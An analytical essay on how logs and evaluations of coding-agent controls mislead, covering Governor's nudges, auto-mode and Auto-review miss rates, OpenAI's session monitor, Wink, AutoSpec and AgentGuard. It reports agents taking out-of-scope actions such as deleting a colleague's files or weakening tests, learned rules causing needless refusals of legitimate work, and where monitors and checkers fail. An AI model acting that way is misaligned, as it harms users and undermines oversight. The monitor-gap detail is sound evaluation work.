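The agent also learns between runs. Its developers advertise that it gets smarter over time because it stores memories and keeps a library of past errors and their repairs, which it consults when similar errors occur. ecosyste.ms' *DunCrew* (2026), a copy of the project's description last updated on March 24, already lists both features, so they were probably active throughout the study. Later runs could therefore draw on more memories and repairs than earlier ones, with or without Governor, even if the prompt and the model stayed the same.

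The workload also changed. There were 101 runs in the four days before deployment, about 25 a day. In the four days after, there were about 61 a day, if the eight days were consecutive. Elsewhere, Deng gives a single user's rate as around 10 tasks a day. A user who sets more than twice as many tasks as before is probably setting different kinds of tasks, and if the new ones were shorter or easier, that alone would raise success and reduce token use.

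### Rules that can fire only late in a run

The comparison within the later period looks much stronger. Runs in which a rule fired succeeded 96.4% of the time, against 86.8% for the rest, and this difference passes the tuner's test (p = 0.02). But the exploration rule can fire only in a run that has lasted at least 12 steps, so if the agent fails on its fourth step, the failure is counted among the runs without a nudge.

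Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* defines immortal time as a period in which the study's design prevents participants from having the outcome. *The influence of immortal time bias in observational studies* (Zheng, Otahal and colleagues, 2023) recounts how two studies in the early 1970s reported that heart transplants lengthened patients' lives. The statistician Mitchell Gail pointed out that patients had to survive the wait for a heart before they counted as transplant patients, so anyone who died waiting counted as untreated.

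The bias can be large. Zheng and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients with a fatal lung disease, about half of whom started a drug after a year's wait. Counting that year as time on the drug made the drug appear to cut the death rate by 45%. Counting it as time without the drug shrank the apparent reduction to 7%, too small to distinguish from no effect. At least 14 of 16 published studies of such drugs had the same flaw as the first analysis.

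A nudge that does nothing can look helpful in the same way. Suppose every task takes 20 steps, the agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, and a useless rule fires after step 12. Overall, 82% of runs succeed. Among runs where the rule fires, 92% succeed, because they have only eight steps left.

Morita, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* that starting follow-up of treated patients at the moment of treatment does not fully remove the bias. Patients who survive long enough to be treated leave the untreated group, which shrinks but keeps everyone who had a bad outcome early. In their simplest model, if half of all patients start a useless treatment after the first period, the treatment appears to halve the risk.

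Governor's un-nudged group shrank even more, because a rule fired in 78% of the later runs. All 246 runs began without a nudge, and 7 of them (2.8%) failed before any rule fired. Dividing those 7 failures by only the 53 runs that never received a nudge gives a failure rate of 13.2%. Deng's figures for the later period would be the same if the nudges had no effect, provided that 7 runs failed before a rule fired, 46 finished before one fired, and 7 of the remaining 193 failed later.

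Separating out the exploration rule makes the pattern clearer. Deng does not report the middle row below, but it follows from the published totals.

| After deployment | Runs | Failures | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rule fired | 146 | 2 | 98.6% |
| Only other rules fired | 47 | 5 | 89.4% |
| No rule fired | 53 | 7 | 86.8% |

Almost all of the advantage is in runs that had already reached a long stretch of exploration. The other rules can fire earlier, and runs where only those rules fired had a success rate close to the 88.1% from before deployment. The exploration nudge may work very well and the other rules hardly at all, or runs that get that far may seldom fail even without the nudge.

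Morita and colleagues remove the bias by matching on elapsed time. They pair each patient who starts treatment with one who has gone equally long without it, and follow both from that moment. In the records of 148,118 Japanese patients taking statins, those who also took a fibrate appeared to have a 17% lower rate of heart attacks and strokes when all the time from study entry was counted. After matching, their rate was 18% higher.

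For Governor, the equivalent comparison would pair each run that got the exploration nudge with a run from before deployment that had also just explored 12 times in a row. Runs in that period averaged 22.2 steps, so some probably had such a streak, though Deng does not report this comparison. Changes in model, memory and workload could still explain any difference between the paired runs.

This bias casts less doubt on the token savings. Rules fire more often in long runs, which use more tokens, so the bias should make token use look higher in the nudged runs. Those runs still used 35% fewer tokens on average than runs before deployment, though a change in the tasks could explain the difference.

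Deng notices that the runs without a nudge were mostly short, simple tasks whose failures came within the first few steps. These runs make up only about a fifth of all runs but contain half of the remaining failures. Adjusting the thresholds of rules that need a long run cannot prevent failures that early. The next round of rule discovery would therefore miss them if it looked only at the nudges, which Governor's log records in detail.

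### Patterns from runs that Governor had already changed

The rules came from 92 early runs, but Deng's main pattern analysis uses all 347, and 71% of those had Governor on. The analysis therefore mixes the agent's own habits with its reactions to the nudges.

Deng's main warning sign is the sequence P-X-P, in which the agent plans, explores and plans again. Of the 42 runs containing it, 7 failed, giving a success rate of 83.3%, compared with 93.8% for the other runs. P-X-P had the lowest success rate of the 15 most common three-letter patterns. Even if none of the 15 were related to failure, there would be about an even chance that at least one would appear statistically significant at the 5% level.

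Governor may also have caused some of these sequences. Its exploration nudge prompts the agent to re-analyse the problem, which is likely to produce a P after a stretch of X. Since most nudged runs succeeded, this could have made planning look safer than it is for an agent that isn't nudged. The nudges may have weakened a real pattern or created a false one, and the pooled figures can't show which.

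Across the 347 runs, the share of exploratory steps had almost no correlation with success (−0.03). Exploration may be harmless, which would make Governor's most active rule, the limit on exploration, unnecessary. But the correlation could also be near zero because the rule prevented the harm that too much exploration would have caused.

Deng compares March with April and finds similar transitions between kinds of step. In both months, verification very rarely follows execution. This is somewhat reassuring, but Governor went live on March 31, so the March runs include its first day. Splitting the runs at deployment would be a cleaner check.

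Better evidence comes from 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, a separate coding agent that worked without Governor. Deng coded them the same way. The longest stretch of exploration averaged 11.0 steps in failed runs and 4.8 in successful ones, and successful runs were nearly twice as likely to verify immediately after an edit. Governor's nudges can't have caused these differences, but task difficulty might have, since harder tasks require more searching and fail more often.

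Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, and their results support only part of Governor's advice. Agents that spent more effort on validation succeeded more often, which fits the nudge to verify. Agents that gathered context before editing also succeeded more often, and a nudge to stop exploring could interrupt that gathering.

### The rule against long runs

Governor's first version included a rule to end long runs, on the assumption that they would fail. Deng disabled it after finding that runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, and presents this as an example of using data to correct a mistaken belief.

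The belief may indeed have been mistaken, since a long run can mean that an agent is steadily working through a large task. But runs of more than 15 steps exclude any that failed in the first 15, so their high success rate is partly due to selection. Most of the 347 runs also took place with Governor on, when a long run had many chances to trigger a nudge. Runs without a nudge averaged only 5.6 steps. The 97.4% may therefore be the success rate of long runs that other rules had rescued.

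If long runs are naturally safe, the rule is always unnecessary, but if the other nudges keep them safe, it is unnecessary only while those nudges stay on. In the second case, a team that later removed the exploration rule would need to reconsider this one too. Disabling the rule was reasonable either way for Governor as it stood, because ending runs that nearly always succeed would do more harm than good.

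The logs cannot separate the two. The most useful runs would be long ones from before deployment, but that period had only 12 failures, and Deng does not say how many occurred in long runs. Even with that number, a difference between the periods could reflect the possible change of model or the agent's growing memory. The later period also has hardly any long runs without nudges to compare.

Deng writes that the tuner found that the rule was hurting performance and flagged it for human review. However, the published counts show that the rule fired in 43 runs and all 43 succeeded, so no comparison of success rates could have shown harm. In the table, Deng uses this 100% success rate to support disabling the rule, yet uses a 98.6% rate as evidence that the exploration rule is the most valuable. Deng does not make clear whether the rule was still sending nudges in those 43 runs or only recording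 when it would have sent them. If it was sending them, Deng counted a high success rate in favour of one rule and against another.

Studies of other agents give mixed evidence about whether longer runs are more likely to fail. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for each of three coding agents, by 12.6% to 82.5%. In Deng's SWE-agent data, failed runs averaged 30.1 steps and successful ones 16.0. Mehtiyev and Assunção explain how such results can mislead. Across many tasks, a single agent's failed runs tended to be longer, because hard tasks take more steps and the agent is also more likely to fail them. But when they compared different agents on the same task, failed runs tended to be shorter.

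One of the paper's examples shows that the number of steps alone reveals little about how a run went. Two agents attempted the same one-line fix to Django, a web framework. One made a single edit, tested it several times and succeeded in 37 steps. The other failed after 36 steps, having repeatedly edited the file, introduced 28 syntax errors and never run the project's tests.

Across all 347 of Deng's runs, length had a correlation of only 0.07 with success, which is compatible with no relationship. The reported average lengths are also inconsistent. One table gives 7.1 steps for failed runs and 8.8 for successful ones, while another gives 22.2 steps before deployment and 14.0 after. These cannot all be averages of the same count over the same runs. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, we can't be sure what a threshold of 12 or 15 steps means.

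### A tuner without a comparison group

The tuner is supposed to catch bad rules by comparing runs with and without a nudge. But Governor nudges every run that meets a rule's condition, which violates positivity. Once the exploration rule is on, the log gains no new runs in which the agent explored 12 times in a row and received no nudge.

To make a fair comparison, Governor looks up how often similar past runs succeeded without a nudge whenever it sends one. If "similar" includes a stretch of 12 exploratory steps, the only such runs date from before deployment. There may be fewer than the 20 that the tuner requires, and no more will be added. The tuner then has no basis for changing the rule, which stays in force untested. If "similar" is broad enough to include runs that never reached 12 exploratory steps, new runs keep joining the comparison group, but they include early failures that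 make any late rule look good. The tuner would then make the rule stricter because of its apparent success.

Changing a threshold creates some new comparisons. Deng raised the exploration threshold from 8 steps to 12 after finding that success differed by less than one point for stretches in between. Runs that explore 8 to 11 times in a row now continue without the nudge, so the log can record how they turn out. The rule still applies to longer stretches, so the log provides no new evidence about those.

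Even with a perfect comparison group, small samples would limit the tuner. If none of 20 runs without a nudge failed, 6 of 20 nudged runs would have to fail for the test to detect harm. Detecting an improvement from 88.1% to 94.3% with reasonable reliability would take more than 300 runs in each group. Several nudges also tend to occur in the same run. The seven rules fired in 427 cases across 193 runs, an average of 2.2 rules per run. A successful run then counts in favour of every rule that fired, including any that did not help.

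## What production records of coding agents leave out

Governor's log came from a single user. The companies that build coding agents have logs of thousands or millions of runs, which makes their figures less subject to chance but can leave them more biased by selection. Most of what these companies publish about failures describes cases that a person or a monitor had already picked out.

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than its user would have approved. With so few cases, the true rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

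More data of the same kind would narrow that range but wouldn't fix a bigger problem, which is that the set contains only actions that an employee denied or a later check flagged. The 17% therefore estimates how often auto mode misses the kinds of action that Anthropic already finds. Suppose people and checks notice half of all overeager actions, and auto mode misses 17% of those but 50% of the rest, because what looks harmless to a person often looks harmless to a classifier too. The overall miss rate would then be about 34%. It could also be below 17% if the unnoticed actions were easier for the classifier to catch, and the 52 cases can't be used to tell which is true.

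Denials also provide few test cases. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. Most of those actions were presumably safe, but when someone approves an overeager action out of habit, it can enter the test set only if a later check catches it. Denials will probably become even rarer, because Anthropic's staff now use auto mode by default and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions. People who see fewer prompts will deny fewer actions, so new test cases will have to come mostly from what auto mode blocks and what later checks flag.

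Some actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without checking them, because users can review and undo them through version control. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes branches and weakens tests, weakening a test would be such an edit, so the classifier's decisions would not include it.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

An independent test found a much higher miss rate. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Claude Code proposed 24 actions that were out of scope according to the benchmark's reference answers, and its checker approved 13 of them, or 54%. That figure is unstable, because the checker approved 10 and then 16 when Yang and colleagues submitted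 the same 24 actions two more times.

Much of the difference from 17% probably comes from what counts as a violation. The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions between them, and 132 of these broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying that it may delete only the user's own files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Someone reading the log would find a request, a matching deletion and an approval, with nothing to indicate a mistake.

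Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests. On the same recorded actions, the share of out-of-scope actions that Claude Code's checker missed fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of authorised actions it wrongly blocked fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. This test was favourable because the added rules came from the same reference answers that defined a violation, and real users may not think of every rule in advance. Still, a team that found these errors in a log would probably tighten the checker, even though a clearer request would have prevented the actions.

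### Flagged sessions

In August 2026 Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval, using real sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, where 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database. By the model's grades, 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

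Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags as well as on how much harm the agent does. With the invented numbers below, the two modes are equally harmful:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 892 | 2,440 |
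| Serious harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Here the pipeline finds 60% of harmful sessions in each mode, but it flags 2.4% of harmless auto-mode sessions and 0.9% of harmless manual ones. This could happen if blocked commands made the pipeline more likely to flag a session, or if auto-mode sessions were longer and contained more that could trigger a flag.

The general relationship is simplest in odds, meaning the number of harmful sessions divided by the number of harmless ones:

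odds among flagged sessions = odds among all sessions × (flag rate for harmful sessions / flag rate for harmless sessions).

Anthropic's two percentages correspond to odds that differ by a factor of 2.7. The whole gap could come from flagging if the ratio of the flag rate for harmful sessions to the rate for harmless ones were 2.7 times as high in manual mode as in auto mode. If it were more than 2.7 times as high, auto mode would be more harmful than manual mode. But flagging could also hide part of auto mode's advantage. If the pipeline flagged harmless auto-mode sessions half as often as harmless manual ones, the same percentages would imply about 18 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 in auto mode, compared with 100 per 100,000 in manual mode.

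Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity, but extra harmless sessions in one group would also lower its percentages at every level. Readers could estimate the harm rate in each mode if they had the flag rates, which the post doesn't give, and a graded random sample of unflagged sessions. They would still have to consider who used each mode. Auto mode wasn't yet the default in May and June, and people may have kept manual approval because they were working on systems where a mistake would be serious.

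### A dangerous command planted on purpose

Anthropic also ran a study in which the number of dangerous actions was known in advance. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what was being evaluated. Partway through each coding session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

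The study gives a real miss rate, 11% for auto mode, because it counts every planted command. That rate applies only to commands like the planted ones. Anthropic found that in most of auto mode's misses on real actions, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A planted command that is clearly dangerous and unrelated to the task leaves less doubt about whether the user agreed. The comparison with people is also limited, because the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a developer would.

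*Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a related exercise by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

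The results on the held-out attacks are good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had seen. The 52 real actions can't be used to check this, because Anthropic also tuned on them. Apollo's headline figure, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, is weaker evidence because it combines the held-out attacks with the shared ones. Anthropic warns that these aren't the miss rates on real traffic.

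| Actions used to test auto mode | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | not given | 7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions that someone noticed | 52 | 17% |
| Out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' tasks | 24 | 54% |

The classifier changed between these tests, so their results aren't strictly comparable. But auto mode did best on failures that people or programs had made up, and worst on those that agents had produced while working.

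### Why agreement with reports is not a miss rate

OpenAI reviews its employees' coding-agent sessions after they end. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and no conversation outside these tests triggered the highest-severity alert.

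According to IT Brief UK, the monitor also flagged every incident that employees had separately reported, and found others that nobody had reported. This is a useful check, because a monitor that missed many reported incidents would be poor. But the monitor could still miss incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic.

Estimating a miss rate from the reports requires assuming that the monitor is as likely to catch a failure that employees report as one they don't. The reported failures could then be treated as a random sample, but the precision of the estimate would still depend on the number of reports, which the article doesn't give. If there were 10 reported failures and the monitor caught them all, that would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%. With 100, the upper limit would be about 3%.

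Employee reports and monitor flags are unlikely to be independent, since some failures are easier to notice than others. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 failures are conspicuous and 900 are subtle. Employees report half of the conspicuous ones and none of the subtle ones. The monitor catches every conspicuous failure and 30% of the subtle ones. It therefore flags all 50 reported failures but misses 630 of the 1,000.

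The planted-command study makes it possible to measure this effect, because the true total is known. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells follow:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
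| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Anthropic had known only about the 143 commands that testers refused, it would have estimated auto mode's miss rate at 4% (6 of 143), when the true rate was 11%. The difference in miss rate between the commands testers refused and those they approved is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

Biologists use a similar calculation, capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. Here it gives 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands. Testers and auto mode caught 943 between them, so the method would predict that 35 had escaped both, but the real number was 110. For OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports, the same method would predict that no incident, reported or not, had escaped the monitor, which is implausible.

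Some sessions also never reach the monitor. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring missed under 0.1% of internal coding traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside exercise that summer that examined, among other things, how much agent activity OpenAI monitors. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. It gives an estimate of only about 75% to 94% for agents that ran on the company's stronger models through a general programming interface.

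### When real traffic contains too few failures

Codex's counterpart to auto mode, Auto-review, checks actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of the rarer dangerous situations to test safety on. They used synthetic cases instead, and Auto-review stopped 90.3% of the overeager actions. Auto-review was running on a different model by the time it was tested on the tasks from Yang and colleagues, where it approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions.

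Trębacz and colleagues used real traffic to measure how seldom Auto-review interrupts users. It approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. This measures friction well, but it is a poor test of correctness because users can be wrong to approve an action. In Anthropic's study, 86% of testers approved a command that they should have refused. Most actions stay inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check them. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720 and denied 7.

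Outsiders can seldom check such figures because the companies' monitoring data are closed to independent researchers (Lim and Neo, 2026, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*). *AgentLogs* (2026) is a public collection of 635,886 sessions of agents working on popular GitHub repositories, nearly all of them run by GitHub's Copilot agent, and it includes sessions regardless of outcome. A researcher could count failures in a random sample of these sessions, which is impossible with a set of flagged sessions. The results might not carry over to private code or to agents that run on a developer's own machine.

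### One developer's list of 118 failures

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tracked three agent tools that edited a personal repository of notes, job applications and scripts every day for six weeks. Its list of 118 failures, reconstructed from commits, change logs, audit reports and a diary, leaves out minor mistakes that the author corrected in conversation with the agent and never logged.

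The largest category is stale documentation, with 48 failures, or 41%. But the author found 35 of those on a single day, because of two audits of the whole repository and not because the agents had suddenly become more careless. Without that day, stale documentation would account for 13 of 83 failures, or 16%.

Whether fixes worked is even less certain. After a fix, 39 of the 118 failures came back, 8 did not, and the outcome of the other 71 is unknown. The recurrence rate was 83% among the known cases, but could be anywhere from 33% to 93% across all 118. The known cases are biased towards recurrence because a failure counted as recurring as soon as it came back, but as not recurring only after seven days without it. For 53 of the unknown cases, the study ended before the seven days were up.

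Audits also found only some of the errors. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested them on 47 real stale statements and 20 planted errors. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, an audit found on average 50% of the real ones and 80% of the planted ones. Nine audits with three different models all missed the same 12 real statements. An earlier audit by a language model had supplied 22 of the 47, so the test probably overstates how well audits work. The difference in detection rates between real and planted errors is a reason to be careful with planted failures generally, including the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

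The study also compares runs with and without a rule, a comparison that ordinary logs cannot provide. The author restored the repository to its state before each of five fixes, then had Sonnet 5.5 repeat the original task three times with the fix and three times without it. The agent declined one task every time. In three of the other four, the failure never occurred, even without the fix. In the fourth, where the fix was an automatic check, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

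A log made with all the fixes in place would have looked much the same for all four rules, showing no failures. Only the replay distinguishes the check that was preventing failures from those that may not have been. But three runs are very few, and a failure that occurs in 60% of runs has a 6% chance of not appearing in any of them. In one task the agent never tried the destructive command that the rule was meant to block, so the replay didn't test the block. Most of the original failures also involved other models. The method is at least quick and cheap as a first screening, since all 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

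### What Wink counts as a recovery

Wink is a runtime control for coding agents at Meta (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, *Wink*, 2026). A separate model reads each run every few steps and sends the agent advice if it finds specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as repeating the same action, ignoring instructions, making changes nobody asked for or calling tools incorrectly. The model flagged at least one of these kinds in 29% of ordinary runs.

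Nanda and colleagues collected 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. They report that the agent recovered in 91% of the runs with one intervention and 79% of those with several. A run counts as recovered if the same misbehaviour doesn't recur in the next 15 steps and the agent makes clear progress. An agent that stops rereading a file in a loop but then edits the wrong file can therefore still count as recovered, and Wink treats the new mistake as a separate case. Another language model judged whether each run had recovered, and about one in seven of the "recovered" verdicts that people checked was wrong.

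The 91% partly reflects how the runs were divided. If the first nudge works, there is less need for a second, so successful nudges tend to end up in the group with one intervention. The recovery rate for the two groups together is 85%. Neither figure measures how much the nudges helped, because some agents would have recovered without them. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some agents had already corrected themselves by the time Wink's advice arrived.

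In a separate experiment, Wink checked a random share of runs for misbehaviour without giving advice, for comparison. It found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks on those runs, and in 15.1% of its checks on runs where it gave advice. The advice therefore removed roughly a fifth of the misbehaviour, which is a real benefit but far less than 91%. Unlike Governor's before-and-after figures, these come from groups that ran under the same conditions.

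The evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.00003 suggests. The p-value was calculated as if about 8,000 checks were independent, but they came from only 1,470 runs. In the extreme case where all the checks in a run gave the same result, it would be about 0.08. The same model also both triggered the nudges and measured their effect. It could read its own earlier advice in the run, and this may have influenced what it counted as misbehaviour.

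A third test avoided that last difficulty by measuring outcomes that don't depend on Wink's judgement. For 15 days, Meta switched Wink on for half of its live traffic. With Wink on, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session, agents used 5.3% fewer tokens, and the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%.

Nanda and colleagues don't know how Wink affects misbehaviour outside its categories. They based those categories on runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" button, then confirmed that the categories were common in ordinary traffic. Users have no reason to press the button for a failure they don't notice, so such a failure is unlikely to have a category. If Wink's nudges made it more frequent, neither the recovery rate nor the misbehaviour rate would change.

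## Experiments that learn new rules from recorded failures

People identified the categories of misbehaviour that Wink looks for by studying disliked runs. Several newer systems automate this work with a program that reads recorded runs, finds where the current rules went wrong and writes better ones. Most experiments on such programs use a fixed set of recordings, so they can test how well a program learns from a log but not how its rules would change the next log.

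### How AutoSpec repairs a rule

AutoSpec, which Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built and describe in *AUTOSPEC*, starts with rules that experts wrote and a set of recorded runs, or traces, that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Its rules combine yes-or-no tests, such as whether a command calls the network or deletes a temporary file. It then repeats four steps:

1. Replay every trace against the current rules.
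2. Collect the false alarms (safe traces that the rules flag) and the misses (unsafe traces that they don't).
3. Find the few tests that best separate the misses from the false alarms, and use them to propose edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, drop a condition, or add a new branch.
4. Score each edited rule set on all the labelled traces, and keep the best one if it beats the current rules.

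In one example, a rule flags every network call it detects. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts that download software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that steals credentials, because it can't detect the way that script reaches the network. AutoSpec adds a branch for scripts that read credentials and contact an outside host.

Ma and colleagues used 191 traces of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. The experts' rule for code gave 31 false alarms and 1 miss, and AutoSpec's version gave 2 false alarms and no misses. For the robots, AutoSpec cut the misses from 35 to 3 but added 4 false alarms.

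These results give F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93. F1 combines the share of flagged traces that are unsafe with the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag, and a perfect score is 1. The paper presents these as results on traces held back from learning, but the robot result covers all 52 unsafe traces in that data set. In a separate test on the 30% of tasks that AutoSpec hadn't learned from, the scores were 0.96 and 0.84, which are better guides to performance on new work.

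### Errors that never get a label

AutoSpec needed only four or five passes, but it used the same traces each time, and no agent ran under the new rules. Every trace also had a label, which is unlikely in live use. Ma and colleagues suggest collecting labels from users as they approve or reject borderline actions.

A miss that nobody notices gets no label, and the consequences depend on what the team does with unlabelled runs. In the earlier example, the labelled failures include 180 blocked deletions of shared branches but only 4 of the 200 cases in which the agent weakened a test. Suppose AutoSpec considers a new rule that would catch all 200 weakened tests and nothing else. If the team labels every unlabelled run safe, the rule appears to produce 196 false alarms. The F1 score of the whole rule set then falls from 0.99 to 0.65, and AutoSpec rejects the rule. If the team leaves out the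 unlabelled runs, the score rises to 1 and AutoSpec accepts the rule.

Wrongful blocks cause a different problem. AutoSpec could correct the experts' 31 false alarms because people had labelled those traces safe. If the rule had blocked the same scripts in live use, the log would not show that they were harmless. A reviewer could still judge a script by reading it. But if users get no approval prompt and nobody reviews the blocks, AutoSpec would have only one of the 32 errors to learn from. That error is the miss, so it would only prompt AutoSpec to broaden the rules.

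Letting some actions through at random is one remedy for selective labels. However, *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) points out that this fails if the random choice covers only actions that already pass the control's threshold, because that excludes the wrongly blocked ones.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) describes an experiment that used a control to train an agent rather than to write new rules. The control checked the agent's tool calls against a written security policy. Successful runs without a forbidden call became good examples, and runs with one became bad examples. Of 71 successful runs that contained a forbidden call, 26 contained a change that the user had requested, so the agent learned from some refusals that were wrong or at least stricter than the task required.

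After training, the share of runs that broke the policy fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and overall task success did not fall. But in the training run for which Yu gives a breakdown, success on travel tasks that required the agent to change something, such as a booking, fell from 64.3% to zero. Gains on office tasks offset this loss in the average. The benchmark had recorded the 26 runs as successes, which was evidence against the control, but the training method excluded them from the good examples.

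### Fifteen rules from 461 failures

*AgentGuard* did run an agent under its learned rules. The 15 rules it derived from 461 failures are all nudges, and the agent receives only those relevant to its current instruction. One covers the failure that the control in the earlier example never catches. Under this rule, when a test exposes a bug, the agent should fix the code and leave the test alone, unless the task asks for a change to the test.

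The data contained this kind of failure because testers had tried to provoke failures. They planted a problem in each task, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, and reviewers marked the agent's mistake in every trace. A log of ordinary work would contain far fewer known examples.

The evaluation used 100 new tasks. Claude Code, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each one three times with the rules and three times without.

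| Share of runs | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour, such as unsafe commands or invented results | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Success on every count | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Reviewers judged that the rules had prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 of the 300 runs. The rules also prevented some legitimate work in 55 runs, including 29 of those 129. The drop in completed work could be due to chance (p = 0.20), but the rise in needless refusals almost certainly isn't. The reviewers could see which runs had the rules, so their expectations may have influenced these judgements.

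Learning from failures alone may partly explain the refusals. Without successful runs for comparison, a program can't measure how often a rule's trigger occurs in harmless work. Every test task also contained a planted problem, so the experiment doesn't show how much work the rules would prevent on ordinary tasks.

The paper covers only one round. If someone repeated the process on the new runs, the additional rules would come from the 80 that still contained abnormal behaviour. Refusing legitimate work doesn't count as abnormal, so the 58 runs with needless refusals would contribute only if they also contained abnormal behaviour. The second round would therefore tend to add restrictions without accounting for the needless refusals that the existing ones cause.

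Other failures never trigger a rule. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) paired a coding agent with LivePlan, a monitor that uses fixed rules to look for patterns such as loops in the agent's actions. The agent failed 152 of 300 bug-fixing tasks, and no rule fired in 35 of those failures (23%). In those 35 cases, the agent had changed the wrong code, written a faulty fix or repaired only part of the bug.

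These 35 failures came to light because every task had tests that a correct fix must pass. A team that lacked such tests and searched LivePlan's alerts for new rules would have no record of them. Even a known failure can be hard to turn into a rule. AutoSpec can only combine the checks in its library, which has 16 to 24 for each kind of agent, and it would be difficult to write a simple check for "changed the wrong function". LivePlan's rules did not come from logs, so this study shows what a monitor can miss but not how learning from its alerts would change the rules.

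### A guard against a violation that never happened

A rule-writing program can also find failures that don't exist. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed language models records of an agent playing a simple board game and asked them which guards to put around the agent. Each record contained 12 short games, with every move tagged as legal or illegal.

The models could choose any of four guards, or none. One guard blocked a "special-rule violation". In the software, this meant only an illegal form of castling, a chess move that the game never generates. The researchers could insert such a move by hand, so they always knew whether the guard had anything to block. Five models each judged every type of record 12 times, for 60 runs per type.

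| Record shown to the models | Runs that added the castling guard |
|---|---|
| Illegal castling moves inserted | 60 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with some squares repeated by coincidence | 15 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with repeated squares planted on purpose | 13 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with other planted patterns, such as a shared column | 0 of 180 |

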